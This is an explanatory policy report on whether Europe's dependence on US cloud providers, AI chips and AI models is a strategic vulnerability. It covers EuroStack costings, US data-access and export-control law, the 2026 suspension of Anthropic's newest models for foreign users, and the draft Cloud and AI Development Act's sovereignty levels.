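# Is Europe's reliance on US cloud, chips and AI models a strategic vulnerability?

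## What Europe buys from US technology firms, and who disputes the danger

European governments and companies keep much of their data with American cloud providers, run AI on American-designed chips and use American AI models. Some Europeans see this as a strategic vulnerability, while others see it as ordinary trade between allies. The European Union has argued for years about digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or bloc to control the technology it relies on. The debate intensified in 2025, when the second Trump administration imposed new tariffs and threatened to retaliate against Europe for regulating its own market. People who call for sovereignty disagree about what it requires. Some say European ownership, others legal control, and others only a real choice of suppliers.

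### Cloud, chips and models

Cloud providers rent out storage, computing power and software from their own data centres, so customers such as ministries and factories do not need their own servers. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers because of their size, lead the European market. The memorandum to the European Commission's draft *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA) of 3 June 2026 puts the combined share of three non-EU hyperscalers at over 70%. EU providers' share of the EU market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since, although their sales are still rising because the market is growing. The largest European provider held about 2% of the market, according to *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025), the founding text of the campaign for a European alternative.

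The most important chips for AI are graphics processors and other accelerators, which carry out many calculations at once. American companies, above all Nvidia, design nearly all of the leading ones, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. The usual statistics don't show this, because they count every kind of chip, including the simple ones in cars. Bria and colleagues report that, by that count, Europe uses about 20% of the world's chips and makes 9%. The EU wants to make 20% by 2030, but its own Court of Auditors has advised the Commission to "urgently carry out a reality check" on that goal. A recent tender, described by Meyers (2026) in *Should the EU’s tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, is more informative about AI. The Commission sought cloud services free of foreign control and found that no European firm could offer one without hardware that non-Europeans control.

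AI models are the programs, trained on large amounts of data, that run chatbots and coding assistants. Since 2017 American developers have built about 70% of the world's foundation models and Chinese developers 15%, according to a 2023 German feasibility study cited by Bria and colleagues. Those figures are old and don't account for how good the models are or how many people use them. The concentration is greater among frontier models, the most capable at a given time. *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, an issue brief by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) in the United States, places the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic in front in mid-2026, with Google, also American, close behind. European laboratories also produce capable models, some open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines. But these laboratories have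 less money to work with. In 2023 investors put €62.5 billion into AI start-ups in the United States and €9 billion into those in Europe.

Customers lose cloud services and most frontier models as soon as the provider closes their accounts, because these products run on the provider's machines. Chips keep working after delivery, so an embargo would hurt customers gradually, as data centres needed to expand or replace equipment.

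Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, brought these weaknesses to the centre of European politics in September 2024 with *The future of European competitiveness*. He treated them mainly as a growth problem. Nobody in the EU had built a company worth more than €100 billion from scratch in fifty years, while all six US companies worth over €1 trillion were founded in that time. According to the report, Europe imported over 80% of its digital technology, and nearly 30% of its "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, had moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021.

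All sides in the dispute have since quoted Draghi's report. He expected Europe's disadvantage in cloud to widen, because the market rewards huge and continuous investment, and asked only that European companies keep a foothold where sovereignty requires one, in security and encryption. "Sovereign cloud" services are meant to meet that need by keeping data and operations beyond the reach of foreign governments. Draghi still saw room for Europeans to lead in selected segments of AI. Elsewhere he wanted European industry to adopt new technology faster, which for now means buying much of it from American companies.

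### When a dependence is a vulnerability

All countries, including the United States, depend on others for some of their technology. Whether this is dangerous in a particular case depends on whether the supplier's government has the power to exploit that dependence, whether it would do so, how much harm would follow, and how quickly the customer could find a substitute.

A bad answer to one of these four questions is not enough to establish a strategic vulnerability. A government may have a power it would never use against an ally, and an interruption that would be ruinous over a year may be a nuisance over a weekend. The power to act is the easiest of the four to document. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, when they receive valid legal process, and in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic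 to withhold its two most advanced models from foreigners. The other three questions require judgement, and the parties disagree about them. Meyers (2025), in *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?*, thinks that a "kill switch", a foreign government's power to stop a service on which others depend, may be very unlikely to be used against Europe's cloud but very damaging if it were. People who accept both points can still disagree about how much to spend on protection.

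### The case for independence

Bria and colleagues want Europe to build its own capacity at every layer of digital technology. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned their report, with support from the foundation Stiftung Mercator, the Brussels think tank CEPS and an institute at University College London. Bria and colleagues count seven layers, from raw materials and energy at the bottom, through chips, networks, connected devices, cloud and software, to data and AI at the top. They argue that foreign control of these layers leaves Europeans under rules that other countries have written for their own security, exposes critical infrastructure to espionage and sabotage, and sends profits and skilled jobs abroad.

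Bria and colleagues propose an industrial policy centred on public purchasing. Public authorities would buy European by default and would have to justify any exception. By 2030, half of the processors and accelerators in critical infrastructure, defence and public administration would have to be European-made. That deadline seems unrealistic, because Intel has cancelled the €30 billion factory it had planned in Germany and Europe has no rival to Nvidia. A European Sovereign Tech Fund would begin with €10 billion and grow to €300 billion over ten years. But Bria and colleagues call complete self-sufficiency "neither feasible nor desirable".

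A business coalition also campaigns under the name EuroStack. Its members include IONOS, which sells cloud hosting, Nextcloud, which sells file-sharing and office software, the search engine Ecosia and the economist Cristina Caffarra, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe tried to take control of its digital stack in 2025*. The coalition summed up its demands in a May 2025 open letter as "Buy European", "Sell European" and "Fund European" (EuroStack, 2025). It calls itself a "non-lobby movement" on the page that carries its *A Proposed Framework for a “Buy European” Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement*, though several of its members would compete for the contracts that such a rule would redirect. Bria and colleagues treat AI as the cornerstone of the project, whereas the coalition says in its summer update that it is not about "sovereign AI" at all, and that the point is for Europe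 to keep the economic value of what it does online.

Support extends beyond the vendors. Members of the European Parliament from the centre-right, the Socialists and the Greens reviewed the 2025 report, and in November 2026 MEPs were pressing public bodies to buy more European cloud services, according to Euronews' *Can Europe’s tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026). *Get over your X*, from the think tank the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues on security grounds that Donald Trump rarely hesitates to turn technological dependence into a weapon and that a change of president would probably not alter this, so Europe should start where the risk is greatest, in space, chips, cloud and AI. But Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London who contributed to the 2025 report, told Tech Policy Press that Europe would be only "slightly better off" if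 European companies replaced the American ones and did the same thing.

### The case for partnership

American suppliers and their supporters first point to what Europe would lose. Google Cloud's *Europe Must Accelerate Cloud Investment to Unlock EUR1.2 Trillion in AI-Driven Growth* (2025) estimates that Europe must triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, at a cost of about €400 billion, and argues that an open investment climate is the best way to raise the money. Google would be one of the investors. The Commission's CADA proposal sets the same target, so the Commission and Google agree that Europe needs more capacity, though not on how to get it.

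The claim that American tools are often better also has support from outside the vendors. Meyers grants that many European services cannot yet match their US equivalents in functions or value for money, and that pushing European companies to buy them could make those companies less competitive. Bauer, in *EuroStack's Hypocrisy*, written for the free-trade think tank ECIPE, adds that several of EuroStack's own backers run their services on Microsoft, Amazon or Google clouds. This is weak support for a charge of hypocrisy, since those companies are complaining about their dependence, but it is rather good evidence of how hard it is to leave. Bauer also argues that shutting out American providers would increase cybersecurity risk. Cloud services do tend to be more secure than a customer's own machines, which is a reason to use a large, competent provider, but it does not settle whether that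 provider should be American.

ICLE argues that Europe's alliance with the United States limits the danger. In its view, the risk depends on whether a provider's home state is likely to use the company against Europe and whether the company could resist. An American firm ordered to harm an ally could litigate, appeal and delay, while a firm answerable to a hostile autocracy could not. European ownership would not make a cloud provider immune, because it would still need foreign chips and software. ICLE would rather have customers hold their own encryption keys and keep the means to switch providers, and have Europe host so much computing that cutting it off would hurt the Americans as well. The June order is a difficult case for the argument that American firms could resist, because by ICLE's own account Anthropic cut off its foreign users overnight.

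Bauer also expects strict "Buy European" rules to provoke US retaliation, and there is some evidence for this. *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank devoted to the transatlantic alliance, cites Trump's post of 25 August 2025 against foreign digital rules and the EU's reply that regulating technology is its sovereign right. But the same evidence also supports those who see reliance as a danger, because if a government would punish its allies for their choice of cloud provider, its hold over the cloud should worry them.

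US business groups are making their case in Brussels. Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group for American companies, described the Commission's Tech Sovereignty Package, which has CADA at its centre, as the most consequential step yet in Europe's digital agenda. In October a technology lobby group warned that leaving American clouds could cost Europe billions and that the Commission had its figures badly wrong. *Tech giants warn Europe ditching their cloud services could cost billions* (Hale, 2026) reported the warning with the comment "but then they would say that". Some EU governments also dislike protectionism. Meyers thinks the Commission presented its proposal as risk management, and avoided the language of "Buy European", partly to reassure them.

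### The selective case

A middle view is that Europe should protect its most critical uses and otherwise keep buying the best technology it can find. The fullest version comes from Meyers, research director of CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators as well as companies. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Qualcomm were among the members that supported the 2025 paper, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its contents. The paper's preference for openness suits these companies better than its argument that Europe cannot plausibly ignore a kill switch.

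Meyers asks governments to name the threat, estimate its likelihood and consequences, and spend accordingly. A European replacement is worth public money if it meets four conditions, though few products would meet them all: the use is especially sensitive; the foreign partner looks untrustworthy or the dependence is entirely one-sided; the sovereign cloud services that American firms offer are demonstrably inadequate; and the European product has a workable technical and business case.

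If Washington cut off a provider tomorrow, a European competitor would be of limited help to customers who had to move their systems at short notice. Meyers would therefore also require providers to reduce their customers' exposure and prepare fall-back arrangements in advance, which is cheaper than building a rival. The paper warns against repeating the mistake of Gaia-X, a European cloud federation that set out to reduce foreign dependence without a sustainable business model. In the longer run Europe should make things that others cannot do without, because its dependence is now one-sided, so a hostile administration in Washington has little to fear from a European response.

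Selective protection may cover very little. The Commission's recent purchase of sovereign cloud services was worth €180 million, while member states have agreements worth at least €10.8 billion with the big American cloud providers. The whole European market, public and private, should reach about €200 billion by 2028. In a cut-off, a protected defence ministry could stay online while banks and hospitals went offline. Meyers concedes that shielding a small part of government computing would leave Europe open to "enormous economic and social disruption".

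The three camps overlap more than their rhetoric suggests. EuroStack does not call for autarky, and ICLE accepts that a European-only rule is at least coherent for a narrow core of government functions. They disagree about the default. EuroStack would require a public buyer to justify choosing a foreign product, while Meyers would require the government to justify excluding one.

### What EuroStack would cost

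The €300 billion figure covers ten years. Bria and colleagues expect the money to come from member states, the European Investment Bank, institutional investors and private capital, so taxpayers would not fund all of it. *Debunking EuroStack myths*, published in defence of the project by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a lobby for smaller technology companies, describes it as public investment equal to about 1.6% of the EU's GDP "annually". That is wrong by a factor of ten, because €300 billion over a decade is €30 billion a year, or somewhat under 0.2% of an economy of roughly €18 trillion.

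CEPS (2025) supported the study, and its research director contributed to it. CEPS argues that the sum is not utopian, comparing it with the €280 billion that it says the US CHIPS Act devoted to a single layer. This comparison makes the sum look smaller than it should, because only about $53 billion of the Act's $280 billion headline total was for semiconductors. Most of the rest was for general research.

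Critics have produced much larger estimates. A technology lobby group put the price of a European stack at over €5 trillion, and Tech Policy Press has repeated that figure as a possible cost. According to the SME Alliance, the group added up the past research and infrastructure spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. If so, the figure is the price of duplicating six global companies, including their iPhones and social networks, which nobody has proposed. It does give some idea of how much Europe would have to spend if it tried to match the hyperscalers in everything they do.

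Bauer's estimates deserve more attention, though they too describe something larger than EuroStack's plan. To match American investment in cloud and related technology, Europe would have to spend $157 billion a year in 2030 and $1.2 trillion a year by 2050, up to 6.4% of its GDP. Bauer also uses ECIPE's estimate that broad restrictions on technology purchases would cost €610 billion a year, or nearly 4% of GDP, and treats those restrictions as largely equivalent to an "aggressive" version of "Buy European". A preference in public tenders that allowed for justified exceptions would cost much less, though Bauer is right that nobody should adopt one without properly assessing its effects.

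EuroStack's supporters answer that dependence is expensive as well. Fermigier (2025) reports an estimate by the consultancy Asterès that European businesses spend €264 billion a year on American cloud and software. The SME Alliance calls this outflow a "dependency tax", but unlike taxpayers, these businesses receive a specific product for their money. The cost of dependence is whatever they pay above the price of an equally good alternative, and the Asterès estimate does not show that amount separately.

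Gonzalez, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the difference and found European clouds three to five times cheaper. In their white paper, they thank IONOS, Nextcloud, Ecosia and Fermigier's own software company, Abilian, among their interviewees, sponsors and mentors, and their calculation favours these companies. They estimate that an organisation of 1,000 users would pay €205,100 a year for IONOS and Nextcloud, compared with about €649,000 for Amazon. The European total leaves out the 50% mark-up for operations and profit that they say they added. Including it raises the total to nearly €308,000 and cuts the cost advantage to about two to one. Only €38,000 of the Amazon figure is for cloud infrastructure and nearly all the rest is for Microsoft licences, so the saving depends on whether 1,000 employees can work without Microsoft's software.

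Even the lowest construction estimate exceeds the money likely to be available. The Commission's proposed European Competitiveness Fund would set aside about €55 billion for digital leadership, less than a fifth of what EuroStack estimates is needed. Member states may still cut that amount.

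## Whether Washington can read European data or cut off services

American law lets Washington obtain European data from a US cloud provider and stop that provider from serving a European customer. Prosecutors need a judge's approval to get the contents of someone's files, but officials needed only a letter to cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026.

### A demand for a ministry's files

Suppose US prosecutors investigating a bribery case want emails that a European ministry stores with an American provider in a Frankfurt data centre. They apply to a US judge for a warrant. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a white paper on the CLOUD Act, they must show probable cause that a specific crime has occurred or is occurring and that the account contains evidence of it. They must also describe the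 data precisely. They then serve the warrant on the provider, sometimes with a court order forbidding it to tell the customer.

Storing data in Frankfurt does not put it beyond the reach of the CLOUD Act, which covers whatever is in the provider's "possession, custody, or control". Congress passed the Act after an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to produce emails stored in Ireland. The Department of Justice maintains that the Act only confirmed an existing power, and that France, Ireland, Spain and other countries claim the same reach over providers in their territory. This is a fair response to the claim that the American rule is unique, but it is less reassuring in practice because US government departments do not keep their files with French cloud companies.

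A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant. The CLOUD Act created a special procedure, with a 14-day deadline, for cases where disclosure would break foreign law. The procedure applies only if the foreign country has signed a data-access agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. The EU has been negotiating one since 2019. Without an agreement, the provider has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which the judge weighs the other country's interests against those of the investigation and may still enforce the warrant.

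But under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Without such a basis, a company must not transfer data because of the foreign request alone, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) allow a company to disclose the data if it can find another ground in the GDPR both for processing the data and for sending it abroad. Otherwise, it risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. A treaty request avoids the conflict between US and EU law because German authorities would review it under their own law, but the process can take many months.

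The Department of Justice concedes that providers "may be forced to choose which country's laws to follow". Article 48 of the GDPR gives an American company a good reason to fight a warrant, but it cannot prevent a US court from penalising the company for refusing. It protects only personal data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to guard other data against unlawful foreign demands, but it cannot prevent US penalties either.

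Encryption affects whether Washington can read the data more than either law does. If the ministry alone holds the keys, the provider can hand over only scrambled files, and prosecutors have to seek the ministry's cooperation. But a service usually has to decrypt documents to search, edit or analyse them, so a ministry that keeps the keys to itself gets secure storage and loses the use of much of the software it pays for. The provider can also still see who used the account and when, and it can still close the account.

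### How often it happens

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that data on French citizens would never go to the US government without French consent. Carniaux said he could not, but added that it had never happened. Sovereignty campaigners have quoted the first half of that answer ever since. He could not honestly have given the guarantee, because no company can promise to disobey a valid court order in its home country.

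Amazon reports that no request since it began counting in 2020 has led it to give the US government content that a business or public body had stored outside the United States. The risk that the US government will obtain a ministry's files through an ordinary criminal warrant therefore looks small. However, such figures come from the providers themselves, and they are less informative about intelligence collection because US law lets companies publish the number of intelligence demands only in broad bands and after a delay.

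### Intelligence collection and the European courts

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) ought to worry a European ministry more than the CLOUD Act does. It lets US intelligence agencies, without suspecting anyone of a crime, compel American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the categories of information and the procedures each year, but not individual targets. Agencies may collect information relevant to American foreign policy, which could easily include a foreign ministry's correspondence. The US intelligence community counted nearly 292,000 targets in 2024.

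The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down an agreement on data transfers between the EU and the United States because of this programme. It struck down the second, Privacy Shield, in July 2020, in the judgment known as Schrems II. The court found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it before an independent tribunal. Companies could still use standard contracts to send data to America, but they had to check whether the data would be adequately protected there.

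President Biden responded in 2022 with an executive order that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. On that basis, the Commission approved a new agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it and lost in September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice the following month, and the framework remains in force unless that court overturns it.

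The General Court judged the framework on the facts of 2023. Since then, President Trump has dismissed the Democratic members of the US privacy oversight board, one of the bodies meant to check that the agencies follow the rules. The framework's legal basis in Europe depends on promises that the White House can withdraw, since a president can revoke the executive order at any time. Even while the framework remains valid, it only makes transfers to the United States lawful and leaves section 702 and the CLOUD Act in place.

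### Chips for some Europeans

US attempts to restrict services and equipment have been less consistent. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control meant to keep advanced AI chips and the trained parameters of the most capable models away from rivals such as China. Eighteen close allies could buy without restriction, including Ireland and nine other EU members, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU*. The other 17 EU members were in a middle tier, limited to about 50,000 leading chips per country over three years, with exemptions for small orders.

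The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists most of eastern Europe in the middle tier, along with Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, was also in that tier. MEPs objected that the rule divided the single market, in which a company is supposed to be able to build a data centre in Warsaw on the same terms as in Berlin. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič argued in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported that researchers feared for their plans to train models on European supercomputers.

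The limits never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. American chip companies had lobbied hard against the rule, so European protests may have had little influence. The Commerce Department did not formally remove most of the rule until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

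### The prosecutor's email

US sanctions on a person or organisation can interrupt their services without any order to a technology company. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies cannot legally provide services to anyone on the sanctions list. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

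Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both versions can be true, because Khan lost his account while the court kept its service. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court took the final step. Claims that the case proves Microsoft shut down an international court are wrong, as are claims that nothing happened.

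In response, the court confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom Washington sanctioned that August, has described losing accounts with American companies such as Amazon and PayPal while living in Europe. Sanctions on an entire ministry would work the same way and do far more damage, though Washington has imposed no such sanctions on an EU government.

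### The order of 12 June 2026

In a letter on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions of its newest model for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released the two versions three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5, but Anthropic considered the weakness minor.

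Anthropic complied at once, although it objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

No ally obtained an exemption. Downing Street asked for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Virkkunen raised the matter with the Trump administration, and a senior Commission official discussed it in Washington in the last week of June. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was waiting for access to Mythos, which Anthropic had offered it shortly before the order. The Next Web counted ENISA among the organisations cut off, but MLex's *EU to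 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the offer had not yet turned into "effective access".

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos, first to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a strengthened safeguard and promised the US government earlier access to powerful new models for testing, quick reports of serious misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard.

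European governments got no comparable commitments. Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with Washington on access to Mythos for its foreign partners, and ENISA did not receive Mythos 5 until September. By then a version 5.1 existed, but the agency still had no access to it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

### Whether it was a kill switch

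Many European politicians thought the answer was already clear. Latombe called it a clear case of a kill switch. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity, which is dangerous to buy from someone who can unplug you. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported President Macron's warning that Europe would not buy models from these companies if somebody could "just flip the switch" overnight.

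Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks in *The Anthropic episode* that they misread the order. He relies on press reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users, including Americans. When the company refused, officials needed a legal tool that worked immediately, and they had no good alternative to export controls. Emergency economic powers require the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the Defense Production Act is designed to make companies produce things, and no agency can recall an AI model as regulators recall a medicine. On this account, officials wanted a global shutdown from the start, and the order named foreign nationals because export controls govern the release of technology to foreigners.

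This is persuasive about motive, and it fits a later account by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Michael said that Anthropic had refused to pull back the model and that within two hours it was under export controls. In his account, the dispute is between a government and a disobedient company, and Europe is barely involved.

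But Christakis's legal argument is more worrying for Europe than its conclusion suggests. If it is right, the quickest tool an American administration has for stopping an AI model applies only to foreigners. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig now tells AI developers to consider whether they need controls that can sort users this way. A company with such controls could obey the next order while keeping its American customers online, so Washington would face much less pressure at home to back down.

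On either reading, the US government showed that it could withdraw a leading AI model from Europe within hours, without notice and without consulting its allies. The episode is much weaker evidence of how much harm a cutoff would do. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, expected little short-term damage, because comparable models from other companies remained available and European governments had not yet built American AI into their essential services. They have built American cloud into those services, so losing a hyperscaler for 18 days would do more harm. The episode also did not show that Washington would cut off Europe in order to hurt it.

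### Restrictions since June

The June order seems to be the only one of its kind so far, but the government has also made informal requests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that in late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request. Such a request needs no legal basis, and a European customer would have nothing to challenge in court. By September ENISA also had OpenAI's newest models, so Europe has not been shut out completely. In October, though, Michael agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line.

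The November rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule also removed its control on exporting the parameters of advanced models. This probably does little to prevent another cutoff like June's, because Fable 5's users only had access to a service running on the parameters, not the parameters themselves. The November rule also requires a licence for advanced American chips going into data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. None of the five countries newly subject to general licensing for such chips is in the EU, but a data centre in Spain that wants to rent computing power to a Chinese customer now has to take American law into account.

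### European opinion

European trust in the United States had fallen well before the June order. In November 2025 the European Council on Foreign Relations polled 25,949 people in 21 countries and found that only 16% of EU citizens regarded the United States as an ally, down from about a fifth a year earlier. About 20% saw it as a rival or an enemy, and most respondents chose neither extreme. The decline probably owes more to tariffs and quarrels over Ukraine than to cloud computing.

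Bitkom, the German digital industry association, surveyed 604 companies with at least 20 employees for its *Cloud Report 2025*. Of these, 78% thought Germany was too dependent on American cloud providers, and half of those using the cloud felt that the new US administration's policies forced them to rethink their strategy. Bitkom's members include both American and German providers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the concern.

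In France, Jordan Bardella on the far right and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left both treated the June order as a matter of national sovereignty, as did most of the likely presidential candidates between them. The Commission's spokesman was more careful, saying that the order illustrated the need for technological sovereignty and that any measures should not discriminate against Europe's partners.

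## Whether Europe can run its public services on a cloud free of US control

European companies can already run many public services on clouds that no American firm owns or operates. Moving all public services to such clouds would take years, and the EU does not plan to do so. CADA, the law the Commission proposed in June 2026, would leave most public computing open to American providers and reserve only the most sensitive part for European ones.

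### Gaia-X, SecNumCloud and a stalled certificate

Germany and France launched Gaia-X in 2020 amid talk of a European answer to the hyperscalers, but it lacked the means to become one. It was an association that owned no data centres and could not make anyone buy from its members. It aimed to link existing clouds through common ways to describe services, check that they followed the rules and exchange data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined, which was odd for a project meant to rival them, though sensible for a standards body. The French provider Scaleway left in 2021, unhappy with their influence. Gaia-X has since published specifications and a labelling scheme, but these do not give a ministry anywhere to store its files.

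France made rules for its own purchases instead. Under its "trusted cloud" doctrine of 2021, state bodies that put especially sensitive data in a commercial cloud must choose one protected from non-EU law. The national cybersecurity agency's SecNumCloud certificate identifies such clouds. To obtain it, a provider must meet a long list of technical requirements, have its head office in the EU and keep the data there. A single non-EU shareholder may own at most 24% of the provider, and all non-EU shareholders together at most 39%. The doctrine allows American software, and ministers invited French companies to license it and run it themselves. Few cloud services have obtained the certificate, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

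France also wanted ownership rules in EUCS, the EU-wide cloud security certificate that ENISA has been preparing since 2019. Drafts from 2022 onwards would have reserved the top grade for providers with European headquarters and protection from foreign law. Italy and Spain supported this, while the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark and Sweden were among those that opposed it as protectionist. A 2024 draft dropped the ownership rules, and Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom protested. The technical work is finished, but the Commission has still not adopted the scheme. It now wants EUCS to deal only with cybersecurity and has moved the argument about ownership into CADA.

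### The hyperscalers' sovereign clouds

American companies sell sovereign clouds too, in two forms. Amazon owns its European Sovereign Cloud through a separate European company. The cloud opened in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026, as part of a planned €7.8 billion investment. Microsoft and Google also license their software to European-owned companies, which run it in their own data centres. Orange and Capgemini run Microsoft's software through a joint company called Bleu, and Thales runs Google's through S3NS. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud offers Microsoft's software to German public administrations.

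Critics accuse the industry of "sovereignty-washing", or selling a service as sovereign when a foreign government still has some power over it. Amazon's offer is the more exposed to this charge. Staff in the EU operate it separately from Amazon's other clouds, and customers can hold their own encryption keys if they accept the loss of some functions. But Amazon wholly owns the company that runs it, and American courts generally assume that a parent can obtain documents from such a subsidiary. German managers who refused to hand over data would be testing that assumption. Amazon says its European staff have their own copy of the source code and could keep the service running if the connection to the United States were lost. That should work for a while, but after some months they would be looking for security flaws in an enormous body of software without most of the engineers who wrote it.

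Bleu, S3NS and Delos are more independent in ownership and operation, because Europeans control the companies and run the machines. A US warrant served on Microsoft or Google should therefore yield no data, provided that the technical separation works. S3NS obtained the SecNumCloud certificate in December 2025. The interior ministry of Baden-Württemberg nevertheless considers Delos not fully sovereign beyond its infrastructure, and warns that data processed with Microsoft's software remains subject to the CLOUD Act. That warning seems too broad, because the Act applies to whoever controls the data, regardless of who wrote the software. A better reason for caution is that SAP, Thales, Orange and Capgemini all do business in the United States, where a court might claim jurisdiction over them directly.

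Software updates are the weak point of the licensed clouds. If Washington forbade Microsoft to supply them, Delos would keep running but become less secure as new flaws were discovered. The licensed clouds can claim, roughly accurately, to protect customers from American warrants, which Amazon's cloud cannot, but both kinds of provider depend on American technology.

### CADA's four levels

Public buyers have no reliable way to check such promises today. CADA would grade cloud services at four Union assurance levels. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) sets out the conditions for each level. At every level, the provider must have a legal base in the EU and keep its infrastructure there. Data must also stay in the EU, though below level 4 the customer can agree otherwise.

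| Level | Who may control the provider | Staff | Software | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone, with few exceptions | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | General security standards | The provider itself, then a national authority |
| 2 | A foreign owner, if the provider proves that no foreign state can reach the data or disrupt the service | In the EU | Foreign software, with code audits and a plan for replacing it | Independent auditors, then a national authority |
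| 3 | Europeans, or owners from a country the Commission has approved | EU citizens in the EU | As at level 2 | As at level 2 |
| 4 | Europeans only | EU citizens in the EU | No foreign company or state may control its development | As at level 2, with a stricter security certificate |

One exception at level 1 excludes providers whose home government makes them report software flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a law, so Chinese companies are probably excluded from every level. The criteria do not cover hardware, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on American chips.

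An ordinary Amazon or Microsoft cloud region in Frankfurt would reach level 1, and the Commission expects the hyperscalers to qualify at that level without much difficulty. At level 1, a ministry knows where its data is but has no protection against an American warrant or an order to cut off service.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud would also reach level 1 and might reach level 2. To reach level 2, Amazon would have to show that access by a foreign state "is prevented" and that its American owner cannot make the European company apply US sanctions. Read literally, this is close to the guarantee that Microsoft's representative could not give the French Senate. The Commission thinks US-owned companies could still pass, with measures such as customer-held keys, separate infrastructure and staff contracts that forbid taking instructions from abroad.

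The authority in the member state where the provider has its main establishment would make the decision. Other countries would have 60 days to object, and the Commission would settle any remaining dispute. Governments that could not agree on EUCS may therefore repeat the argument whenever an American subsidiary applies for level 2.

The impact assessment places licensed clouds such as S3NS at level 2. The legal text may allow them a higher level, because its software conditions for levels 2 and 3 are nearly identical. If auditors accept that S3NS is under European control, and that Google only licenses the software and takes no part in delivering the service, nothing obvious in the annex keeps S3NS out of level 3. Parliament and the Council should settle which level applies, because it determines whether American software can run some of Europe's most sensitive systems.

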